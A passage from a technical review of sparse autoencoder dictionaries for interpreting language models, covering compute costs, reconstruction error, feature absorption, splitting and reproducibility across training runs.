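Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. In its May 2024 announcement, Anthropic called finding a full set "cost-prohibitive" with its techniques at the time.

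Neither document includes the calculation, but an example with invented figures shows that the claim is plausible. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and activation vectors of 16,384 numbers, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose also that a dictionary of a million latents needs 16 billion training tokens. Training a dictionary of a billion latents at one site would then take about 250 times as much compute as training the model if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of latents, and about 23 times as much if it follows OpenAI's GPT-4 trend. The dictionary's weights, gradients and optimiser state would fill about 520 terabytes, the memory of more than 6,000 H100s.

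This supports the view that compute limits how complete a dictionary can be. Templeton and colleagues called the amount of compute required untenable and asked for much more efficient algorithms, either to use less compute per latent, for example with a mixture of experts, or to learn rare features from less data.

### Concepts without their own latent

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state, which together identify New York City. In the same way, 50 latents for regions and 50 for kinds of place could distinguish up to 2,500 combinations. The dictionary may therefore have lost less information than the 40% of London boroughs without their own latents would suggest.

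Anthropic's researchers measured how reliably a latent fires on its own concept. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages, totaling 20 million tokens, for relevance to each of four concepts from the earlier study. Several latents seemed to cover a broad topic together, although it was unclear whether this fully explained why latents sometimes didn't fire on relevant passages. Too few passages were relevant to the Golden Gate Bridge to measure its latent.

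Combinations of latents are harder to use than single latents. Someone who wants to know when a model is representing a particular borough has to work out which combination corresponds to it and check that no other borough produces the same one. Each extra latent also counts toward the limit on how many can be active on a token.

### Dictionaries for one subject

Researchers can also change the training text to make a rare concept more common. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text, but only in writing on a subject that makes up one ten-thousandth of that text. Within that subject, the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens. If the frequency rule holds there, an SAE with about 100,000 live latents would have an even chance of having one for the concept. Showing the SAE 1,000 examples would take 100 million tokens instead of a trillion. Width and data would each fall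 by a factor of 10,000, so compute would fall by a factor of 100 million.

Covering 10,000 such subjects would again take a billion latents in total, but each token would pass through only 100,000 of them, so the whole collection would need a ten-thousandth of the compute of a single dense dictionary. Switch SAEs are designed for the same saving and have the same drawback of duplicated latents. Here, the duplicates would be latents for grammar and other common patterns.

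Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested a version of this idea. They started with a few examples of a subject, retrieved similar passages from a large corpus, and finetuned an existing general dictionary on them. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. They then compared this dictionary with the same one finetuned on the general corpus, using the ten tokens that each latent most promotes. The specialised dictionary's latents covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four A6000 GPUs.

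They also tested how useful the dictionaries were for stopping a classifier of biographies from using gender. Five example biographies were enough to retrieve 8 million tokens for finetuning. The table shows the classifier's lowest accuracy across four groups, one of which is male nurses. The narrow dictionary keeps only 4,096 of the original 32,768 latents.

| Dictionary | General | Specialised |
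|---|---|---|
| Full width | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full width, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth width | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth width, classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Before the classifier was retrained, the specialised narrow dictionary did slightly better than the full-width general one. That is a large reduction in width, but Muhamed and colleagues made the narrow dictionary by discarding latents, and one trained at that width from the start would probably have done better. Retraining the classifier also removed almost all of the advantage at full width. The subject model had only 70 million parameters.

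Finetuning on a subject still favours its most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(tL))

where L is the loss on one example and t sets the strength of the tilt. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.3, but the tilted loss with t = 10 is 0.76. Training with a strong tilt covered more rare tokens and made the latents' explanations more predictive. It also takes more computation and can converge more slowly.

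In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries from scratch on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They report that these explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had trained on billions of tokens. By the operation count, training a 131,072-latent dictionary on one H100 would take about 11 minutes with their data, compared with 31 hours with Gemma Scope's. Some latents responded to specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

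They conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. Their results do not establish this, because the researchers did not list medical concepts and check for each one, as Anthropic did with boroughs. They also put all the questions into the same format, which may have made the activations easier to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise reporting the data and supervision used for each dictionary in such comparisons, since better coverage of a subject can be mistaken for a better design.

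### Whether safety-relevant concepts are rare

Many broad concepts related to safety appear often enough in training text for a small dictionary to have latents for them. Anthropic's 1-million-latent dictionary had latents for honesty and for AI escaping human control. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised, because training text contains many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They thought it more important to learn when these latents activate than to establish that they exist.

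Latents for more specific concepts can be rare. In the September 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Bricken and colleagues report that even the 34-million-latent dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones covered resources for dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the most important latent for recognising harmful prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens.

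The result is preliminary and comes without coverage figures, but it helps answer the question that the frequency rule left open. Sonnet had not changed, so at least some of the missing features were already in the model, and the SAE had failed to learn them because its training data contained too few examples. For a danger that researchers can name, adding relevant text to that data is therefore likely to take much less compute than widening the dictionary 83-fold.

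The remedy depends on knowing what to add. Muhamed and colleagues warn that poor or unrepresentative starting examples can produce a dictionary that misses the relevant concepts. Nobody can supply starting examples for a danger that nobody has thought of, so the chance of finding a latent for it still depends on how often it occurs in the training data.

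## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Concepts without latents are only one reason that a reconstruction differs from the real activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies everything the dictionary leaves out, including the floor that OpenAI's scaling curves seem to approach. A wider dictionary can reduce this remainder if it consists mostly of features not yet learned, but will help little if the remainder comes from the SAE's design or from structure that no list of directions can represent.

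### Two measures of the same damage

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, "loss recovered".

The older measure, like "predictions preserved" in the comparison of Switch SAEs, counts zeroed activations as 0%:

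loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Setting the residual stream to zero deletes almost everything the model has computed so far, which makes L_zero, and therefore the denominator, very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.18 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.18)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 98.2%. A dictionary that raised the loss to 3.0, a severe degradation for a language model, would still score 90%.

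The compute measure gives a much worse result because language models improve slowly as their pretraining compute grows. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.18, a model whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.18 performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute. This is the better measure of how much performance the reconstruction loses. But it doesn't mean that the dictionary contains only a tenth of what GPT-4 knows, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute would still know a great deal. The figure also covers only one layer, and replacing the activations at several layers would probably raise the loss further.

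Widening the dictionary recovers some of the lost performance. When Gao and colleagues widened it while keeping the number of active latents fixed, the damage to predictions fell along with the reconstruction error, and a power law related the two. Some of the damage may also be easy to repair without more width. In smaller models, Karvonen removed 20% to 50% of it with a short finetuning on the model's predictions.

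The size of the error also depends on which directions the measure weights most heavily. Xiao and Wilson compared SAEs trained on a model's output scores with SAEs trained on the same information after undoing the output matrix's stretching. The SAEs trained on the unstretched activations reconstructed those activations better in all 18 settings tried on three language models, while the SAEs trained on output scores reconstructed the scores better in 17 of the 18.

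### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the original activations. For SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that training could keep lowering the reconstruction error without making the reconstructions more faithful to the model.

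The result depends on what counts as a random error. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a vector equally likely to point anywhere mostly points in directions the model makes little use of. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used random directions that better match how real activations vary. Compared with these, SAE errors no longer looked exceptionally harmful. An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison was flawed because its directions came from subtracting the original activation, as Lee (2024) points out. Heimersheim later added a note to *Interim research report*, where that comparison appeared, saying he had become less confident in the report's results on sensitive directions.

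An SAE error seems to do about as much harm as an ordinary change of the same size in the activation. That makes reconstruction error a more reasonable training target than Gurnee's result suggested, but it also means that the part the SAE misses affects the model's output.

### The part of the error that a matrix can predict

Engels and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's error they could predict from the activation with a single matrix. They collected about 247,000 activations for each test from text passages, using Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with published SAEs. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the others. This splits the error into two parts:

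x − x̂ = Bx + r

where B is the fitted matrix, Bx is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error.

A missing feature can produce purely linear error. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), where each number measures one feature, and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error is (0, 2). A matrix that drops the first number and keeps the second predicts this error exactly on every token. Now suppose the dictionary has both latents, but the first sometimes fires at 2.6 instead of 3, depending on which other latents are active. No single matrix can predict that error, because it depends on the SAE's thresholds.

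Across the SAEs tested, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. The share was smaller for wider dictionaries. At the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew with L0 held fixed, so almost all of the improvement came from a reduction in the linear error. For example, if a wider dictionary lowers the normalised error from 0.30 to 0.20 while the nonlinear part stays at 0.15, the linear part falls from 0.15 to 0.05, or from a half to a quarter of the error.

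If this continued, widening the dictionary would never bring the error in that example below 0.15. Engels and colleagues' fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain too. Both conclusions extrapolate beyond Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were few SAEs to compare. It also fell when more latents were active on each token.

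The definition doesn't guarantee that linear error comes from features the dictionary hasn't learned, or that nonlinear error comes from mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has. Since x is a linear function of itself, the nonlinear error r is, apart from its sign, the part of the reconstruction x̂ that no matrix could produce from x. An SAE could recover half of the features perfectly and still have some nonlinear error, because separating overlapping features takes a nonlinear step. When learned and missing features overlap, Engels and colleagues therefore treat the nonlinear error as an upper limit on the SAE's own mistakes.

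They checked the interpretation with artificial activations made from an SAE's own latents, so they knew which features were present. They removed latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the amounts they had added at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged somewhat like SAE latents.

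Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error and found a small difference between them. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and automated explanations of its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher. If the nonlinear error contained no features, we would expect a larger gap. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, even if widening the SAE doesn't reduce it.

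Larger SAEs also mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. For SAEs of different widths at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the smaller SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted the larger one's error well. A laboratory could therefore use a small dictionary to forecast where a large one will fail before training it.

### Noise, dense signals and curved concepts

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post by Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom, lists several possible reasons for imperfect reconstructions: researchers may train SAEs badly, allow too few active latents, or make wrong assumptions about how models represent concepts, or the SAEs may miss a signal that is dense or hard to learn. These reasons have very different implications for compute.

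Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor comes from unstructured noise, for which they estimate a width exponent close to zero. A floor made of noise would matter little for understanding the model, because noise contains nothing to interpret. But adding the missing part back improves predictions more than it would if the model ignored most of that part. Pure noise is therefore unlikely to account for most of the error at the widths tested so far.

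The missing part could instead be a dense signal, which is information present on most tokens. The sparsity limit makes this information hard to represent, because each latent used for it displaces another on almost every token. Researchers have often suspected that latents that fire very frequently are training faults. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are real features, based on a study of their geometry, function and origin. If so, penalizing frequent firing, as Google DeepMind did in *Gemma Scope 2*, may push some useful signal into the reconstruction error.

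If the signal is dense, changing the design would help more than adding width. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel, which would handle a few directions on every token without using up active latents. This would take little compute but leave part of the activation outside the interpretable dictionary, much as a skip connection does in a transcoder.

Some concepts may also not be single directions. Engels and colleagues point to earlier findings of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on a circle if two may be active at once. If only one may be active, the dictionary needs many more latents, and each added one reduces the error by a little less than the last. More width can therefore reduce this error, although *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature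 manifolds* warns that the extra latents might represent common curved features instead of rare new ones. Width would not help with the "onion-like" representations that researchers have found in small recurrent networks, because these do not lie in any linear subspace. It is unclear whether large language models use anything similar.

### The limits of a one-layer encoder

Even a perfect dictionary gives a poor reconstruction if the encoder picks the wrong latents. Sparse coding, an older technique, searches for the best combination of latents separately for each activation. An SAE's encoder approximates that combination in one step, with one matrix and a simple nonlinear function. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's result and the best possible one.

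Suppose a dictionary has four latents in three dimensions, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). On one token, the first two features are present with strength 1, so x = (1, 1, 0). If each encoder row equals its latent's direction, the dot products with x are 1, 1, 0 and 1.2. The fourth is the largest although its feature is absent, so a TopK encoder with k = 2 would keep the fourth latent and drop one of the correct two. A search through all pairs of latents would find that the first two reconstruct x exactly.

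Different encoder weights could fix this example, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no weights can fix every case. The theorem covers activations with M dimensions that contain up to K of N possible features, where K is at least 2 and N is larger than M. It assumes that M is large enough, and the feature directions separate enough, for a search to recover the features. The encoder first multiplies the activation by a matrix, so its values before the nonlinear step can vary in at most M independent ways. The correct feature values vary in more ways than that, and applying a function to each value separately can't make up the difference.

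This limit applies to every input the assumptions allow, but real activations might avoid the bad cases. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the activations, sparse coding matched the true activations over 10% better than an SAE did. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

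They also trained two dictionaries of 16,896 latents each on GPT-2 small, one with an ordinary ReLU encoder and one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer of 8,448 units.

| Measure | Ordinary encoder | Encoder with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| Active latents per token | 35.7 | 31.1 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% |
| Median automated interpretation score | about 0.6 | 0.83 |

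The larger encoder gave lower error with fewer active latents, and much better explanations. But it has over 11 times as many weights as the ordinary one, so by the usual count of six operations per parameter, the whole autoencoder takes about six times as much compute per token. An ordinary dictionary six times as wide might have lowered the error by as much or more. The difference in interpretability is more striking, though O'Neill and colleagues say it still needs explaining. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders. A powerful encoder could also find patterns that the subject model does not use.

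Engels and colleagues tested a better way to choose latents in modern dictionaries, using JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They kept the SAEs' directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor choices by the encoder therefore seem to explain little of the error in these dictionaries, though gradient pursuit may have missed better choices. The directions were also learned with a simple encoder, and training with a better one from the start might produce different directions.

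More recent theory hasn't removed the concern. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the gap as zero only when the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find the best combination for each activation. If the encoder turns out to be an important cause, a laboratory could spend compute on a better encoder or a longer search instead of on more latents.

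### Features that are too rare to register

Extra width addresses unlearned features more directly than it addresses other causes of reconstruction error, but rare features barely affect the average error. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and accounts for 10% of the activation's variance when it does, leaving it out adds about one ten-millionth to the normalised error. An error close to its floor is therefore weak evidence that few features remain unlearned. A laboratory could double the number of rare concepts in its dictionary and see almost no change in the scaling curve.

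The latents can also keep changing after the error has levelled off. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values. With limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the directions in different dictionaries were hardly more alike than a random baseline. More training could still be useful at that point, even though the error doesn't show it.

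### Error nodes and features spread over several layers

Researchers who trace circuits can't ignore the error, because the parts of a circuit have to add up to what the model computed. Marks and colleagues developed a method called sparse feature circuits that writes each activation as

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + ε

where each z is a latent's activation, each d is its direction, and ε is the reconstruction error. The circuit then contains a separate error node for ε at each point where the researchers use an SAE. Anthropic's circuit studies do the same with cross-layer transcoders. This makes the sum exact, but the error nodes have no labels, so any influence that passes through them remains unexplained. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project, notes that they often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar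 prompts.

Researchers measure a node's influence by running two contrasting prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They copy the node's value from the second run into the first and record how far the model's output shifts from "has" toward "have". Doing this separately for every node would take too much compute, so they usually estimate the effects from gradients.

The project studied sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where Gemma 2 2B has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". It scored performance on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every node set to its average value. Replacing the last token's residual-stream error nodes with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced the score to 0.13, so the error contained something essential for this task. The error nodes also contained information about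 the particular prompt, since copying them from the contrasting prompt pushed the model toward the other verb form.

One possible explanation is cross-layer superposition, a hypothesis from Anthropic in which a model builds up a feature over several layers. A dictionary trained on one layer would capture only an unfinished version of the feature and might leave it in the error. If this were the full explanation, restoring the finished feature at a later layer should reverse the damage. The researchers expected a single latent for plural subjects at layer 18 to be enough, but it took about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 to raise the score to between 0.75 and 0.85.

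This result is consistent with cross-layer superposition but doesn't establish it. The error nodes might contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, and these could activate the later latents. A commenter also suggested that removing the errors might simply give later layers unfamiliar inputs, though that would not easily explain why the errors contain information about the prompt. The researchers had also found that averages could be misleading. When they kept only prompts on which the model was confident, one circuit's score fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

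If features are spread over several layers, widening a dictionary at one layer won't recover them, and the compute would be better spent on crosscoders or cross-layer transcoders. The project tried to test this by training crosscoders, but too many of their latents died. Engels and colleagues used a simpler method to connect layers, predicting a later SAE's error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, and explained 6% to 10% of it. Researchers could use such predictions to trace a small part of an error node back to latents with known meanings, without training a wider dictionary.

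## Whether wider dictionaries find new features or divide old ones

A latent added to a dictionary can respond to something no earlier latent covered, or it can take over part of what an earlier latent covered (feature splitting). Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show both. The smallest, with 1 million latents, has one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven more specific ones. The 4-million dictionary also has a group of latents about earthquakes that have no counterpart in the smallest one.

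The San Francisco family grew as fast as the dictionaries, the largest of which has about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest. If every family grew at that rate, a wider dictionary would describe the same subjects in more detail and add no new ones. The earthquake latents are evidence against this, as is Anthropic's finding that wider dictionaries cover rarer concepts. The value of extra width therefore depends on what share of the added latents cover new subjects, and on whether that share falls as dictionaries grow.

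### Why sparsity favours specific latents

Suppose every punctuation mark activates a general feature for punctuation and one of three specific features, for full stops, commas and question marks. The four features are at right angles to each other and have strength 1, and the three marks are equally common. The table compares three dictionaries for this data.

| Latents | Width | Active per mark | Squared error |
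|---|---|---|---|
| One for punctuation in general | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One general and three specific | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three specific, each including the general direction | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The third dictionary is as accurate as the second, with fewer latents in total and fewer active at a time, so training for sparsity favours it. But it has no latent that fires on all punctuation, even if the subject model uses that feature.

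Sparsity also favours merging unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination, so only one is active. If all directions have length one, the L1 penalty is also lower, because the "blue square" latent needs an activation of 1.41, while the two separate latents need a total of 2.

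Merging takes more width as the number of combinations grows. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 merged ones, so a wide dictionary could use 80 extra latents without representing anything new. TopK training also favours merging, even without an L1 penalty, because representing a coloured shape with one latent instead of two lets another latent reduce the error elsewhere.

### Absorption

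In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced this in a small artificial example with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions.

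They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, at right angles and with length one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Activation when both features are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 − δ |
| Specific | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 1 |

The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁), which equals f₁ + f₂ for any δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and the general latent is inactive. The proof allows the specific latent's direction to become longer than one, but the conclusion also holds if its length is fixed at one, because the total activation still falls from 2 to 1.41.

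Absorption can also be partial. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

### The first-letter task

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with no doubtful cases, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and studied the activation on the new word's token. They measured absorption as follows:

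1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and use the rest for testing.
2. Find the latent that best detects the letter. Add further latents for as long as each one raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. If a letter needs several latents, it has split.
3. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
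4. On those tokens, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's correct answer. Count a case of absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction partly matches the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, a latent for words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction matched that of a probe for words beginning with S only about a fifth as well as the general latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's answer about the first letter, but had no significant effect if the part of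 its direction that matched the probe was removed first, so the "short" latent was supplying the first-letter information.

Chanin and colleagues applied the method to Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption rates were higher in the wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. No dictionary had latents that detected first letters as well as the probes did. In sparse dictionaries, the latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. In dictionaries with more active latents, they missed fewer words but made more false detections. The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

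*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later applied this method to a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, an average of 40 of them active per token, and found an absorption rate of 0.49. The true extent may be greater, because the method ignores partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents.

First letters may be unusually prone to absorption because each letter applies to thousands of tokens, and many common words have their own latents. A concept with fewer common special cases might have fewer gaps. But the researchers found these gaps only because they had labels and a probe. Someone relying on a latent to detect deception would probably have no complete list of deceptive texts to check it against, and could easily miss a kind of deception that another latent had absorbed.

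### Counting new latents by stitching

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate new latents from finer versions of old ones. They take a latent from a wide dictionary and add it to a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information the narrow dictionary lacked. If it rises, the narrow dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

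Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they classified a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower dictionary, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, latents below this threshold tended to reduce the error when added. For the Gemma dictionaries, they set the threshold at 0.4.

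One new latent, from a dictionary of 1,536 latents, responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest match in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrow dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent was active than on other tokens, while the wide dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

Of the 1,536 latents in the wider dictionary, 657 (43%) were new. The other 879 covered roughly the same information as the 768 latents in the narrower one. Doubling the width therefore added 657 new latents and about 111 that described old information in more detail. Bussmann and colleagues, however, summarise the same research as finding that only a third of latents are new when a dictionary doubles in size. Even then, two-thirds of the *added* latents would be new, because they make up half of the doubled dictionary.

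If that share stayed at two-thirds, the number of distinct features would still grow in proportion to width, though more slowly than the number of latents. Growth would be less than proportional only if the share of added latents that find new features fell as dictionaries grew. This pair of dictionaries can't show whether it does. The narrower one had only as many latents as GPT-2 small's activation vectors have dimensions, so doubling it could be expected to add many new features. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries as wide as Anthropic's.

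The threshold can also misclassify merged latents. A "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it narrowly counts as old. A latent that merges three equally strong features has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new. This mistake could be more common in wide dictionaries, which have more room for such combinations.

### Breaking latents into parts

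To find merged latents directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions instead of on the model's activations. The first SAE had 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304, and about four of them were active for each latent in the first SAE.

Many of the resulting descriptions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system included parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test the descriptions, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's parts and asked it which of five latents they described. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

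The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced each part's direction with the closest direction from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to be partly combinations of latents already in a narrow one.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest may be information specific to Einstein. Even a successful decomposition doesn't show that the subject model uses the parts. The model could have a separate feature for Einstein that points in a similar direction to its features for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

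### Different random seeds, different latents

If wide dictionaries were approaching the subject model's true list of features, two training runs that differed only in their random starting values should find mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two TopK SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

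They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared.

They then trained seven more dictionaries from different seeds, for a total of nine. On average, 35% of the latents in each dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These add up to over 100,000 latents, more than three times the width of any one dictionary. Some of them had good explanations. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 on a detection test. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs were easier to explain.

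The share of latents in common fell as the Pythia dictionaries became wider and as more latents were active, but rose with longer training. In a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared, but the subject model was different, so width can't explain the whole difference from 42%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Incomplete training may account for part of the effect, because each latent in a wider dictionary gets less training from the same number of tokens.

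The training method also affects how many latents two runs share. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of narrower L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that runs shared over 90% of their latents. Agreement between runs is desirable but doesn't make a dictionary correct. The L1 penalty favours absorption, for example, so two runs could learn latents with the same gaps.

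In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The latents that usually reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. This offers an explanation for the 100,000 unmatched latents other than a huge number of undiscovered features, so they are not necessarily a reason to train much wider dictionaries.

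In synthetic data where a feature occupied several dimensions, different runs recovered the same small subspace but divided it into different latents. On this account, many of the unmatched latents come from dividing the same information differently. Adding up the latents from several runs would then greatly overstate the number of features.

### When common features use up the dictionary

Features that occupy several dimensions could also take latents away from rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this problem, and the earlier limit on the growth of features comes from that model. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curved shape, such as a circle for the days of the week. The paper reports that when SAEs were trained on points on a circle, extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly, each covering a shorter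 arc, until there were dozens of them.

As before, the i-th most common feature has a frequency p_i proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and m_i latents reduce its error to m_i^(−β). In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the loss equally wherever it went, which requires

m_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features converges. Each common feature then takes a fixed share of the dictionary, however wide it becomes. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, γ is 4/3, and the most common feature takes about 28% of the latents and the second about 11%. If β is larger than α, each common feature's share shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the number of features with latents grows in proportion to width.

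A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was curved, with a much smaller β, and every other feature needed only one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the curved one.

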